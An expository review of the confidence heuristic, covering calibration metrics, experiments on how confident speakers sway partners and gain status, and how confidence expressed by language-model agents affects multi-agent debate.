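# The confidence heuristic in human groups and in language-model agent deliberation

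## What confidence, calibration and status mean, and how agents deliberate

The confidence heuristic is the rule of judging a claim more likely to be right the more confidently someone states it. People rely on it when they must choose between opinions they cannot check. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, gave pairs of students such a choice. Both students saw the same nine photographs of suspects. Each also had an E-FIT, a composite face of the kind British police build from a witness's description, which their partner could not see. One E-FIT closely resembled one of the photographs and the other resembled none, but neither student knew who had the good likeness. They had two minutes to talk before each circled a face. Both earned 40 pence if they agreed on the culprit, 20 pence if they agreed on an innocent person, and nothing if they disagreed.

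Students describing faces to each other also said how sure they were. One student asked a partner for a percentage, heard "near 75 to 80", and replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7." The student deferred to the partner's higher confidence without being able to tell whether the partner had a better picture or a bolder temperament.

Language-model agents face a similar choice when several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. For both people and models, whether it is wise to follow whoever is surer depends on several different things that people call "confidence" in everyday speech.

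### Private and expressed confidence

Private confidence is the certainty a person holds. Expressed confidence is the certainty a speaker conveys by wording, number or manner. Pulford and colleagues recorded both by taping the students' conversations and having them write down, after each choice, how sure they were, from 0 to 100, that they had picked the right face. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction between uncertainty, a broad internal state that may never be expressed, and confidence, the overt expression of that state.

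Listeners can observe only the confidence a speaker expresses. The heuristic therefore works only if speakers express the certainty they privately feel and that certainty rests on knowledge. Thomas and McFadyen, who introduced the heuristic as a piece of game theory, assumed a social norm to this effect. The first condition fails when a salesman vouches for a car he doubts, and the second fails when a sincere speaker has misjudged the evidence. A listener may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

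### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of stated confidence, and a speaker can have either without the other. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

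A person answers ten questions. On five she says she is 100% sure, and four of those answers are right. On the other five she says she is 80% sure, and one is right. Her confidence helps predict which answers are right, since her "100%" answers are right four times as often as her "80%" answers. But her average confidence is 90% and her accuracy is 50%, so she is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

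Researchers measure this in three ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence level, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win by betting on the more confident of the two answers.

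In symbols, with $N$ answers sorted into bins $b$ of size $n_b$, and with $c_j$ and $z_j$ for the confidence and outcome of answer $j$:

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|acc(b) - conf(b)| \qquad Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (c_j - z_j)^2$$

For the speaker above, ECE is half of 0.20 plus half of 0.60, or 0.40. Her Brier score is 0.36, and most of it comes from the four wrong answers at 80%. Her five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the wrong answer has it in one, and the other 8 are ties, which count half. AUROC is therefore (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. The table compares her way of talking about these ten answers with two others.

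| Stated confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on five answers, 80% on five | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| The same two groups, restated as 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second row shows how a listener could reinterpret her remarks after learning her habits. The ranking stays the same, which is why *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same AUROC. The third row shows the opposite failure. A speaker who always quotes her overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, but she doesn't help a listener pick out the right answers. A good Brier score is harder to get this way,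 because the score reaches its minimum only when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies.

For a group, the difference matters most when a listener compares speakers. Suppose a colleague is right 60% of the time when saying "60%", while the overconfident speaker is right only 20% of the time when saying "80%". A listener who follows the higher number will choose the much less reliable answer. Good discrimination within each speaker does not prevent this mistake. The speakers need a common scale, or the listener needs to know how to convert between their scales.

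Steyvers and Peters note that AUROC depends partly on how good the answerer is at the task, so a higher AUROC may reflect more skill at answering rather than more insight into one's own errors.

### Overconfidence and status

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy or ability warrants, and psychologists have used the word for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them:

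- Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five quiz items right, when he got three, has overestimated his score.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself higher among others than one really stands, like the student who thinks she came top when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, and do the same for other quantities, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

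People who make one of these errors do not necessarily make the others. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation does not require vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about anyone else's, so they pull both guesses towards what they expected beforehand, and the guess about others further. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10, but the quiz is very hard and everyone scores 2. A typical student might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, which is both overestimation and underplacement.

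The studies of status measure overplacement by comparing where people rank themselves with where they actually rank. Researchers usually test language models by asking for their confidence in each answer, and Moore and Healy show that this item-by-item measure cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. So an "overconfident" student in a status experiment and an "overconfident" model on a benchmark have made different errors, and a result about one does not apply to the other without further evidence.

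Status is the respect, prominence and influence that a group grants a member. Researchers measure it by asking people who have worked together to rate one another on such things as how much each influenced the decisions and how much respect each commanded. A member's status is the average of the ratings they receive. Self-ratings would be a poor substitute, since people who overrate their ability may well overrate their status too. Persuading someone on one question also differs from having status, since the student who said "let's go 7" yielded once but might have thought no better of the partner afterwards.

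### A round of multi-agent debate

An agent, in the experiments on models, is usually one running instance of a language model with its own prompt. Multi-agent debate is a procedure in which several such instances answer, read one another's answers and revise over one or more rounds. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the form that later work has mostly kept:

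1. Each agent gets the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning.
2. A program pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response.
3. All agents write their new answers at the same time, so none reads another's revision before making its own.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Later versions commonly end with a majority vote over the last answers. In an example from Du and colleagues, two agents calculate the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent guessed 225. The second worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and gave the correct total of 595. After they read each other's responses, the first agent changed its answer to 560, which was still wrong, and the second kept its answer. After another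 exchange, both gave 595. The first agent had made a beneficial revision, from a wrong answer to a right one. If the second agent had switched from 595 to 225, that would have been a harmful revision.

The baseline for any debate is a vote over the agents' first answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, treat this vote as a debate of zero rounds, and their main tests compare it with debates of two, three and five rounds among five agents. Any harm or benefit from reading confident peers shows up as a difference from that baseline.

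In the plain procedure, nobody asks the agents how sure they are. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, add this by having each agent attach a score from 0 to 10 to its answer, which its peers then read. They also describe the common case in which all the agents are copies of one model, so their answers differ only through random sampling. In the E-FIT study, one student in a pair had evidence that the other lacked, and confidence could reveal it. Copies of one model have the same training and the same question, but each may produce a different line of reasoning. A copy that sounds surer therefore has no evidence that the others lack, though it may have reasoned better.

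### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is a number the model states. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to answer and to score its answer from 0 (no belief) to 10 (full confidence). They divide the score by ten to compare it with a probability.

The second way a model expresses confidence is through its wording. A model that writes "might" or "probably" conveys less certainty than one that writes "is". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected hedging expressions, had people score the confidence each conveys, and built a tool that converts hedges into scores. However, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models use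 the same marker for substantially different levels of internal confidence on different datasets. A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer, which *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares with hedges and numbers. Stated numbers and wording together make up verbalised confidence.

Token-probability confidence comes from the scores a language model computes as it generates text. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and scores every candidate for the next token. On multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues convert the scores $z_k$ of the option letters into probabilities with the softmax formula, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If options A to D score 4, 2, 1 and 1, the model's confidence in A is about 0.81. In free-form responses, no single token holds the answer, so they sample several responses, group those that mean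 the same, and measure how widely the responses spread across the groups.

Token probabilities and stated numbers correspond only loosely to private and expressed confidence. Zhang and colleagues caution that token probabilities are often miscalibrated themselves and are not ground truth about the model's knowledge. They can also depend on the context in which they are measured, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares the stated number with token scores from three contexts, one of them just after the word "Guess:". Token probabilities do resemble private confidence in that the other agents in a text debate can't see them. Those agents also have no face or tone of voice to go by, so a confident peer can sway them only through words and stated numbers.

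### Three views of confidence

One view is that confidence is useful evidence because people speak more firmly when they know more, so a listener who shares their interests does well to follow the most confident speaker. According to the status-enhancement account, overconfidence is common because it helps people gain status, whether or not their ability matches their confidence. On a third view, listeners judge calibration. They assume a speaker's confidence is justified until they see the speaker be confident and wrong, and then they trust the speaker less.

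All three accounts predict that a group will follow a confident stranger in its first decision, so an experiment that measures only that decision cannot distinguish between them. They differ on how closely confidence follows knowledge and whether the speaker gains by exaggerating. Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to people with common interests, which excludes a used-car dealer's assurances to a buyer. But competition for status gives even members of the same team a reason to sound surer than they should. The accounts disagree most about what happens once the group learns who was right. If listeners judge calibration, a confident speaker who proves wrong should lose more credibility than a hesitant one who made the same mistake. If overconfidence raises status even after it is exposed, the confident speaker should still rank above the hesitant one.

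Agents in a standard debate cannot apply that last test, because the prompt contains only the question and the previous round's answers. Unless a designer adds a record of how often each peer has been right, an agent cannot learn that a peer's "9 out of 10" is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct.

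## The view that confidence is useful evidence of knowledge

Two people who want the same outcome often know different amounts about how to reach it. Thomas and McFadyen's 1995 model of the confidence heuristic shows how such a pair could settle on the right choice even when the better-informed person can't share that information directly. Pulford and colleagues published the first experiment on the whole theory in 2018.

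### A game with common interests

Pulford and colleagues illustrate the theory with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between two restaurants, Thai Break and Pasta Milestone. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred Thai Break. Ben knows nothing useful about either. Both friends would in fact enjoy Thai Break more, but a meal at either place is better than failing to agree and missing out. The table represents these outcomes with the payments, in pence, from the E-FIT experiment.

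| | Ben chooses Thai Break | Ben chooses Pasta Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Ava chooses Thai Break | 40 each | 0 each |
| Ava chooses Pasta Milestone | 0 each | 20 each |

If both friends knew the table, they would have nothing to discuss. But Ben can't tell which restaurant is worth 40. The heuristic gets them there in four steps, each of which needs an assumption:

1. Ava's evidence makes her surer than Ben. This assumes that private confidence rises with the strength of a person's evidence.
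2. Ava sounds as sure as she is. This is the social norm that Thomas and McFadyen assumed, though Pulford and colleagues think the habit may be automatic or even instinctive.
3. Ben takes her confidence as a sign that she knows more, and he agrees. This is only sensible if she has no reason to mislead him, which is why the friends need common interests.
4. Both go to Thai Break. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because going elsewhere alone pays nothing.

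Thomas and McFadyen proved that the confidence heuristic reliably produces the best joint choice in games where one outcome is better for both players than any other.

The rule also works when both people have some evidence and it points in different directions. Suppose Ava's evidence for Thai Break is the kind that is right 80% of the time, and Ben has heard a remark in favour of Pasta Milestone that is the kind that is right 60% of the time. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, and either restaurant was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, the probability that Ava's choice is better is

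$$q = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + (1-a)b}$$

where $a$ is the reliability of her evidence and $b$ the reliability of his. Here $q$ is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73. Agreeing on Thai Break is worth 34.5 to each of them on average, and agreeing on Pasta Milestone is worth 25.5. If each insists on their own evidence, they get nothing. Since $q$ is above one half whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, the friends do best by following whoever has the stronger evidence. They don't need to compare the evidence itself, as long as each of them reports an honest and well-calibrated percentage.

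No one gains by bluffing, either. If Ben is 60% sure but says he is 90% sure, the friends go to Pasta Milestone, and his expected payoff falls from 34.5 to 25.5, as does Ava's. The best argument for trusting confidence among people with common interests is that a speaker who exaggerates ends up worse off too. But this only discourages deliberate exaggeration. If Ben sincerely thinks his evidence justifies 90%, he'll make the same mistake without knowing it.

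### How listeners respond to confidence alone

Nine years later, the psychologists Price and Stone (2004) used the same name for nearly the same idea without knowing of Thomas and McFadyen's definition. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, they asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Wake Forest University had earlier reported that, in the research, which used 24 fictional stocks, two thirds of the students would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

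The students also assumed that a more confident advisor knew more and had made more "categorically correct" judgments, meaning forecasts on the right side of 50%. This may explain why "making extreme likelihood judgments is impressive to others," as Stone told Wake Forest University (2001). But the students were inferring greater accuracy from more extreme numbers alone. If one advisor gives a stock a 70% chance of rising and another gives it 95%, both are categorically correct if it rises and both are wrong if it falls.

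In Price and Stone's experiments, students followed confident advisors, as the theory predicts. The theory also holds that confident people usually know more, but the experiments can't test this because the researchers wrote the advisors' forecasts. Pulford and colleagues add that research of this type has mostly used imaginary decisions with no money at stake.

Karmarkar and Tormala challenged even this half in 2010. They proposed that non-experts persuade better when they sound certain and experts when they sound unsure, because people find the mismatch interesting and pay more attention. In one experiment, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010), participants read a favourable review of a new restaurant. Some believed the reviewer was a renowned food critic, and others that he was a network administrator at a community college who normally ate fast food. The researchers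 also varied how certain the reviewer sounded.

In *Uncertainty, Expertise, and Persuasion*, Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024) repeated the restaurant experiment with 1,018 people, after fixing the method and analysis in advance. They found no sign that expertise reversed the effect of certainty. If anything, certainty helped the expert more, with an effect of 0.28 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.52), compared with 0.10 for the non-expert (−0.10 to 0.34). The effect was 0.18 (0.01 to 0.36) across both reviewers, and 0.25 (0.12 to 0.37) in an extension that controlled for the reviewer's stated reason for being sure or unsure.

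These results support the confidence heuristic, but the effect is small. With a difference of 0.18 standard deviations, a randomly chosen reader of the confident review would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the hesitant one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A small effect makes sense for a restaurant review, because readers can weigh what the reviewer says about the food and lose nothing by disagreeing.

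Some listeners also prefer less confidence. *When Less Confident Forecasts Signal More Expertise* (2025) reports that reflective thinkers consider a moderately confident advisor more expert than a highly confident one, unless the situation seems to allow great certainty. This seems to conflict with Price and Stone's third experiment, in which students who enjoyed thinking more liked the extreme advisor, if anything, more than other students did. The 2025 paper also found that people treat variation in an advisor's confidence as a sign of expertise, so an advisor who is less confident on average can seem more expert if their confidence varies more. Considering variation would be a sensible refinement of the heuristic, since an advisor whose confidence varies might be responding to the evidence.

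### When the confidence comes from evidence

Pulford and colleagues tested the full chain from knowledge to confidence to persuasion by controlling the evidence and letting participants form their own confidence. They first gave the faces and E-FITs to people working alone. These people picked the intended face 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one, slightly worse than guessing among nine faces. Good likenesses also made people much more confident. Those who had a good likeness and picked the intended face were 71% confident on average, while those who had a poor likeness and picked another face were 38% confident.

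In the main experiment, 28 pairs of students each judged 23 sets of faces. On 16 sets, one partner had a good likeness and the other had a poor one, and each student had the good one half the time. On the other seven, both had good likenesses or both had poor ones, which stopped the students from working out the pattern.

The second experiment replaced the faces with simple geometric shapes. Forty-one pairs had to decide which of two shapes was closer in size to a target. Both partners saw the same two shapes but unknowingly had slightly different targets. The clear target was close in size to one of the shapes, and the ambiguous target was midway between them. Working alone, people chose the intended shape 90.5% of the time with the clear target and 53% with the ambiguous one. The third experiment used the same shapes with 39 new pairs. Some sat face to face, while the others sat in separate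 rooms and typed to each other on Slack, an instant-messaging program.

The table shows how often each partner prevailed. The third column is a baseline for how often both partners would have chosen the right answer if they had ignored each other. It is the product of the success rates of people working alone.

| Task | Pairs | Both right if they ignored each other | Better-informed partner prevailed | Less-informed partner prevailed | Disagreed |
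|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, in person | 28 | 5% | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes, in person | 41 | 48% | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, in person or by chat | 39 | 48% | 85% | 10% | 6% |

On the face task, students with poor likenesses chose the right face 60% of the time after talking to their partners, compared with 7% for people working alone. The better-informed students' loss was much smaller than this gain. They chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 73% for people with the same evidence who worked alone. If anything, the 61% figure understates the better-informed students' influence, because when one of them misread a good likeness and talked a partner into the wrong face, the researchers counted that as a win for the partner.

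Students with better evidence also reported more confidence, by 12 points on faces, 16 in the first shape experiment and 11 in the second. The researchers collected these ratings after each discussion, because asking beforehand might have made people cling to their first answers. The ratings therefore partly reflect the conversation. A student whose partner has just agreed feels surer, and in the third experiment, students with strong evidence who persuaded their partners more often were also more confident. The experiments show clearly that better evidence led to more influence. They show less clearly how much of that influence came from confidence, since a student with a good likeness could also point to a matching hairline or earring.

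That alternative is less plausible for the shape task, because people can say little about why one shape looks closer in size than another. One entire conversation consisted of a student asking "A?", the partner replying "A", and the first student saying "Yeah". The better-informed partner still prevailed about 85% of the time on this task.

Pulford and colleagues expected text chat to weaken the effect, since it removes facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. They found no significant difference between chat and face-to-face talk in confidence or in how often the better-informed partner prevailed. With about twenty pairs in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but it shows that people don't need to see or hear each other for the heuristic to work. When students who were typing expressed confidence, they tended to use numbers. More often, they didn't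 discuss confidence, and the partner with better evidence proposed an answer first.

Students proposed an answer first on 73% of the trials where their evidence was strong and 27% of those where it was weak, so proposing first was a fairly good sign of knowledge. But students who often proposed first were also more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong (a correlation of 0.40) or weak (0.43). Speaking first without proposing an answer had no such link to persuasion. It often meant low confidence, as when someone opened with "So which one do you think?"

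Personality measures predicted persuasion only when a student's evidence was weak. In that condition, students who were more dominant or scored lower on openness to experience persuaded their partners more often. A forceful person can therefore mislead a partner in this game, but not often, because students with weak evidence prevailed on only about one shape trial in ten.

### When arguments do the work

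Success attributed to confidence may actually come from good explanations. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) argue this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* for intellective tasks, which are problems whose answers can be demonstrated with logic or mathematics. On such problems, one person with the right answer often persuades a whole group. If people were only following the most confident member, they should do so even when that member is wrong.

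In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The students then read a printed argument from another participant, with no words such as "obviously" or "I guess" to show how sure that person was. Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

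The next experiment used a harder puzzle with 215 people online. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 switched after reading an argument for the right one, while none of the 19 who had understood the puzzle switched the other way. People who were more confident in the wrong answer were no less likely to switch. The more confident half switched 42% of the time and the less confident half 36%, a difference small enough to be chance. Trouche and colleagues also tried the argument for the right answer on an altered puzzle for which it was invalid, and it persuaded only one person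 in 26.

People also followed arguments when they could see and hear how confident everyone was. In a third experiment, 98 Swiss students tried the same puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. Correct answers rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven of the groups analysed had at least one member who had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. The researchers excluded one group that rejected the right answer because "married" and "not married" might not cover widowers. Many students then solved new puzzles with the same structure on their own, which they could hardly have done if they had only deferred to a confident classmate.

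Earlier studies had suggested the opposite. Trouche and colleagues report that Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) gave pairs easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that person's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong. Zarnoth and Sniezek also found that confidence predicted influence better on intellective tasks than on matters of judgment. Trouche and colleagues reply that in some of the earlier experiments people chose from a list, so a person with the right answer might have guessed it and had no argument to offer. Their own experiments avoided this problem by checking that people who were right could explain why. This makes the experiments a good test of what sound arguments can do, but unlike many real discussions, in which the person who is right may have only a partial explanation.

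Trouche and colleagues asked French ten-year-olds how much profit a collector makes by buying a stamp for €60, selling it for €70, buying it back for €80 and selling it for €90. The answer is €20, but many children said €10 because they treated the repurchase as a €10 loss. The most confident child often won the argument even when wrong. In 7 cases the child with the right answer was not the most confident, and the group got the right answer in only 4 of them. On two other arithmetic puzzles, groups got the right answer in 11 of 12 such cases. The researchers suggest that children who could add up the stamp transactions correctly still struggled to explain what was wrong with the other answer. Earlier experiments with adults found the same pattern on a similar problem.

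Arguments prevail when the person who is right can show why and the others know enough to follow. Confidence has more influence when people can't easily put their reasons into words, as when they judge the likeness of a face or the size of a shape. It also prevails on logical problems when the right answer is hard to defend. Thomas and McFadyen had suggested that the heuristic applies best when people can't communicate their information directly, so Trouche and colleagues limit its scope without contradicting it.

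Pulford and colleagues see the same division in their results, since the heuristic worked better for shapes than for faces, and the faces gave people more to discuss. But the face task also had nine options instead of two and was harder even for people with good evidence, so the comparison can't isolate the role of discussion. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) made a cleaner comparison in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. They found that a surprising right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

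### Where the heuristic fails

The heuristic becomes less reliable when a speaker can profit from a listener's mistake. In *Confidence Signalling Aids Deception in Strategic Interactions*, Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman (2025) reused the shape task with new payoffs. Each player earned 30 if both were right and 20 if both were wrong. If only one was right, that player earned 60 and the other got 10 or nothing. The players knew that their evidence might differ in quality, but not who had the better evidence on a given trial.

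On 63% of trials, the better-informed player still proposed the right answer first. On 31%, that player waited for the partner to propose something, and on 6% opened with a lie. Players who lied and stuck to it averaged 54, while those who told the truth from the start averaged 36. The researchers interpret waiting as an attempt to seem unsure, so that the partner would stick with a bad guess. But waiting helped much only when the player then lied. Most of those who waited eventually gave the right answer aloud, and they averaged about 37, hardly more than the players who were honest throughout.

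Distrust also caused errors, as partners wrote down the wrong answer about 20% of the time even when the better-informed player opened with the truth. Overall, the less-informed players were right on 74% of trials, compared with at least 86% when partners with similar shapes had common interests. This was still well above the 53% that people achieved alone with the ambiguous target, so a conflict of interest made confidence less informative but not useless. *Communication and Common Interest* (2013) reaches a compatible theoretical result. In its models, signals can be informative even when speaker and listener rank the listener's options in opposite orders, though this result does not extend to games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

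Confidence can also mislead when it loses its connection to evidence, even if the partners are honest. Nearly everyone is overconfident on some questions. In the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, people with the wrong answer were 75% confident on average, and their most common rating was the maximum. Other people know the answer but sound unsure. Trouche and colleagues cite work by Aramovich and Larson, who found that people who were the only ones with the right answer sometimes withheld it because they weren't confident enough.

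In the restaurant game, if Ava's and Ben's confidence is unrelated to their evidence, following the more confident friend is like tossing a coin between their choices. Each then averages 30, which is less than the 34.5 they would get by following the better evidence but still far more than they would get by failing to agree. The heuristic does worse than a coin toss when the less-informed friend is regularly the more confident one, because it then keeps picking the worse choice, and each friend averages 25.5.

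Common interests are supposed to discourage people from exaggerating their confidence, but the payoffs in the game cover only the meal. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note that advisors may knowingly give overconfident advice because they expect to benefit from it, and Ben might hope to gain status among his friends.

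## The view that unjustified confidence wins status

Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) argue in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* that overconfidence is common partly because it brings people respect and influence. For example, if Ben sounds sure about a restaurant and his friends conclude that he knows about food, they may follow him next time too.

Earlier explanations of overconfidence focused on self-esteem. People like to think well of themselves, and biases in what they notice and remember help them do so. PsyPost's *Why are people overconfident so often* gives the example of college professors, 94% of whom think they do above-average work. But flattering beliefs can lead to bad decisions, so it is puzzling that so many people hold them. Anderson and colleagues looked for a social benefit that might outweigh this harm.

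In this account, people who overrate their ability at a task believe they are able, so they act as able people do, speaking up, offering answers and seeming at ease. Their colleagues can rarely observe ability directly, so they take this behaviour as a sign of competence. Groups then defer to the members they think most competent, which is also an assumption of expectation states theory, a sociological account of rank in groups.

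The listeners in this chain apply the confidence heuristic to a speaker whose confidence exceeds their knowledge. The speaker's sincerity may even help convince the listeners, since people who believe in their own ability have nothing to hide.

### Separating overconfidence from ability

Able people tend to have both a high opinion of themselves and high status, so a correlation between self-ratings and status would prove little. Anderson and colleagues therefore removed the part of each self-rating that actual performance could predict. If $S_i$ is the percentile where person $i$ places themselves and $A_i$ is the percentile they really reached, the method fits a straight line to everyone's results:

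$$S_i = \alpha + \beta A_i + e_i$$

The leftover $e_i$ is a person's overconfidence score. It is positive when they rate themselves higher than others with the same performance usually do. The table shows the scores of three imaginary students in a group whose line is 50 + 0.3 × actual percentile.

| Student | Actual percentile | Self-rated percentile | Self-rating predicted by the line | Overconfidence score | Self-rating minus actual |
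|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 20 | 50 | 56 | −6 | +30 |
| Omar | 50 | 80 | 65 | +15 | +30 |
| Ruth | 90 | 90 | 77 | +13 | 0 |

The leftover $e_i$ has no correlation with measured performance. Subtracting actual rank from self-rated rank, as in the last column, would be simpler, but good performers would tend to get low scores. Since they also tend to gain status, overconfidence would look less rewarding than it is.

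The drawback of this method is that the score no longer measures quite what its name suggests. Ruth rates herself accurately, yet she scores almost as high as Omar. Nina overrates herself by 30 points but is scored as underconfident. If $e_i$ predicts status, then people with higher opinions of themselves gain more status than equally able people with lower ones. That is close to the claim that unjustified confidence wins status, but some of the people who gain status may, like Ruth, have an accurate view of themselves.

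Noise in the test causes a further problem. Suppose people's self-ratings reflect their true skill but not their luck on the day, and 70% of the variation in test scores comes from true skill. The fitted line then removes only 70% of the skill that went into the self-ratings, and the other 30% stays in the overconfidence score. A partner who notices and respects that skill will seem to be rewarding overconfidence.

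### From self-regard to status

In the first of six studies, Anderson and colleagues had 38 pairs of students place cities on a map. Students judged how well they had done compared with others, and partners rated each other's competence and status. Overconfidence predicted how competent a student seemed to their partner (r = 0.36) almost as well as ability did (0.39). The correlations with status were 0.26 for overconfidence and 0.33 for ability.

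Overconfidence accounted for about 7% of the variance in status and ability for about 11%, based on the squared correlations. Ability's share is surprisingly small, given that the task had right answers and the partners had worked on it together. If people learn that little about a partner's ability from working with them, a confident manner could considerably affect their judgment. But with only 76 students, these estimates are imprecise. Treating the students as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.26 between overconfidence and status runs from about 0.04 to 0.46, so overconfidence might matter as much as ability or hardly at all.

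A confident stranger also has an advantage in a brief exercise between two people, so the second study followed 243 MBA students who worked in teams for seven weeks. The researchers gave the students a list of real and invented names, events and works, and measured overconfidence by how many of the invented ones, such as "Queen Shaddock" and "Galileo Lovano", they claimed to recognise. Students who claimed to recognise more of them had higher status in their teams at the end of the seven weeks. Anderson told PsyPost that the other team members did not see these students as narcissistic.

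The list of names had nothing to do with the students' teamwork, so team-mates can't have been responding to skill at that task, which makes the result less vulnerable to the problem of noisy tests. But claiming to know Queen Shaddock may not be overconfidence. Keller, Bieleke and colleagues (2021) describe overclaiming as a correlate of overconfidence whose causes and effects on behaviour are still in question. A student might tick the name to look cultured, without believing that they knew it, whereas the theory begins with a sincere belief. Overclaiming is also a different error from overplacement, which the map study measured.

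The study measured status with a single question. Such a crude measure usually weakens a correlation, so it probably didn't create this one. But it can't show whether the overconfident students had more influence over decisions, more respect, or just more prominence.

In their fourth study, Anderson and colleagues looked for behaviours that could explain why overconfident people seem competent to others. Coders watched videotapes of people working together and recorded what each person did. The researchers then used a Brunswikian lens analysis to identify behaviours that both went with overconfidence and led others to see a person as competent.

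Overconfident people talked more, used a more confident tone, offered more information and answers, and seemed calmer and more relaxed. Observers read these behaviours as signs of competence. None of them requires boasting, so a listener who distrusts boastful people would have no reason to distrust them. But offering answers can also be a sign of knowledge, as it was for the students in Pulford and colleagues' study who proposed an answer first, so a group that ignored such behaviour would lose useful information.

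### Dominance and the appearance of competence

Anderson and Gavin Kilduff had already seen part of this pattern in 2009, when they studied why dominant people, who tend to be assertive and take charge, become influential. In their first study, described in Austin Job Site's *Does dominant equal competent* (2009), 17 teams of four students had 45 minutes to design an environmental organisation or a commercial website, with a $400 prize for the best team. Members then rated one another. They rated the most dominant people highest for general intelligence, and also for dependability and self-discipline, although they could not have learned much about those last two traits in 45 minutes.

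The second study used maths problems, so the researchers could check who was right. They videotaped the groups and later looked up the students' scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. According to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*, students judged the most talkative members to be the smartest, even when those members gave more wrong answers than quieter ones. The leaders' SAT scores were no better than anyone else's. Anderson explained that dominant people "jumped in first and nobody questioned what they said".

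Management-Issues' *Survival of the loudest* reports Anderson as saying that the most dominant quarter of the students gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36% of the time. These figures suggest how reasonable listeners might misjudge ability. Suppose the group works through 100 problems and half of each student's answers are right. A dominant student gives about 32 right answers and a quiet one gives 18. A listener who remembers only the number of right answers will think the dominant student is better at maths. To see that the two are equally good, the listener must also count the wrong answers.

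The 2009 studies support the later part of the chain, in which assertive behaviour makes people look competent and looking competent brings influence. They did not compare self-ratings with performance to isolate overconfidence, which is different from dominance.

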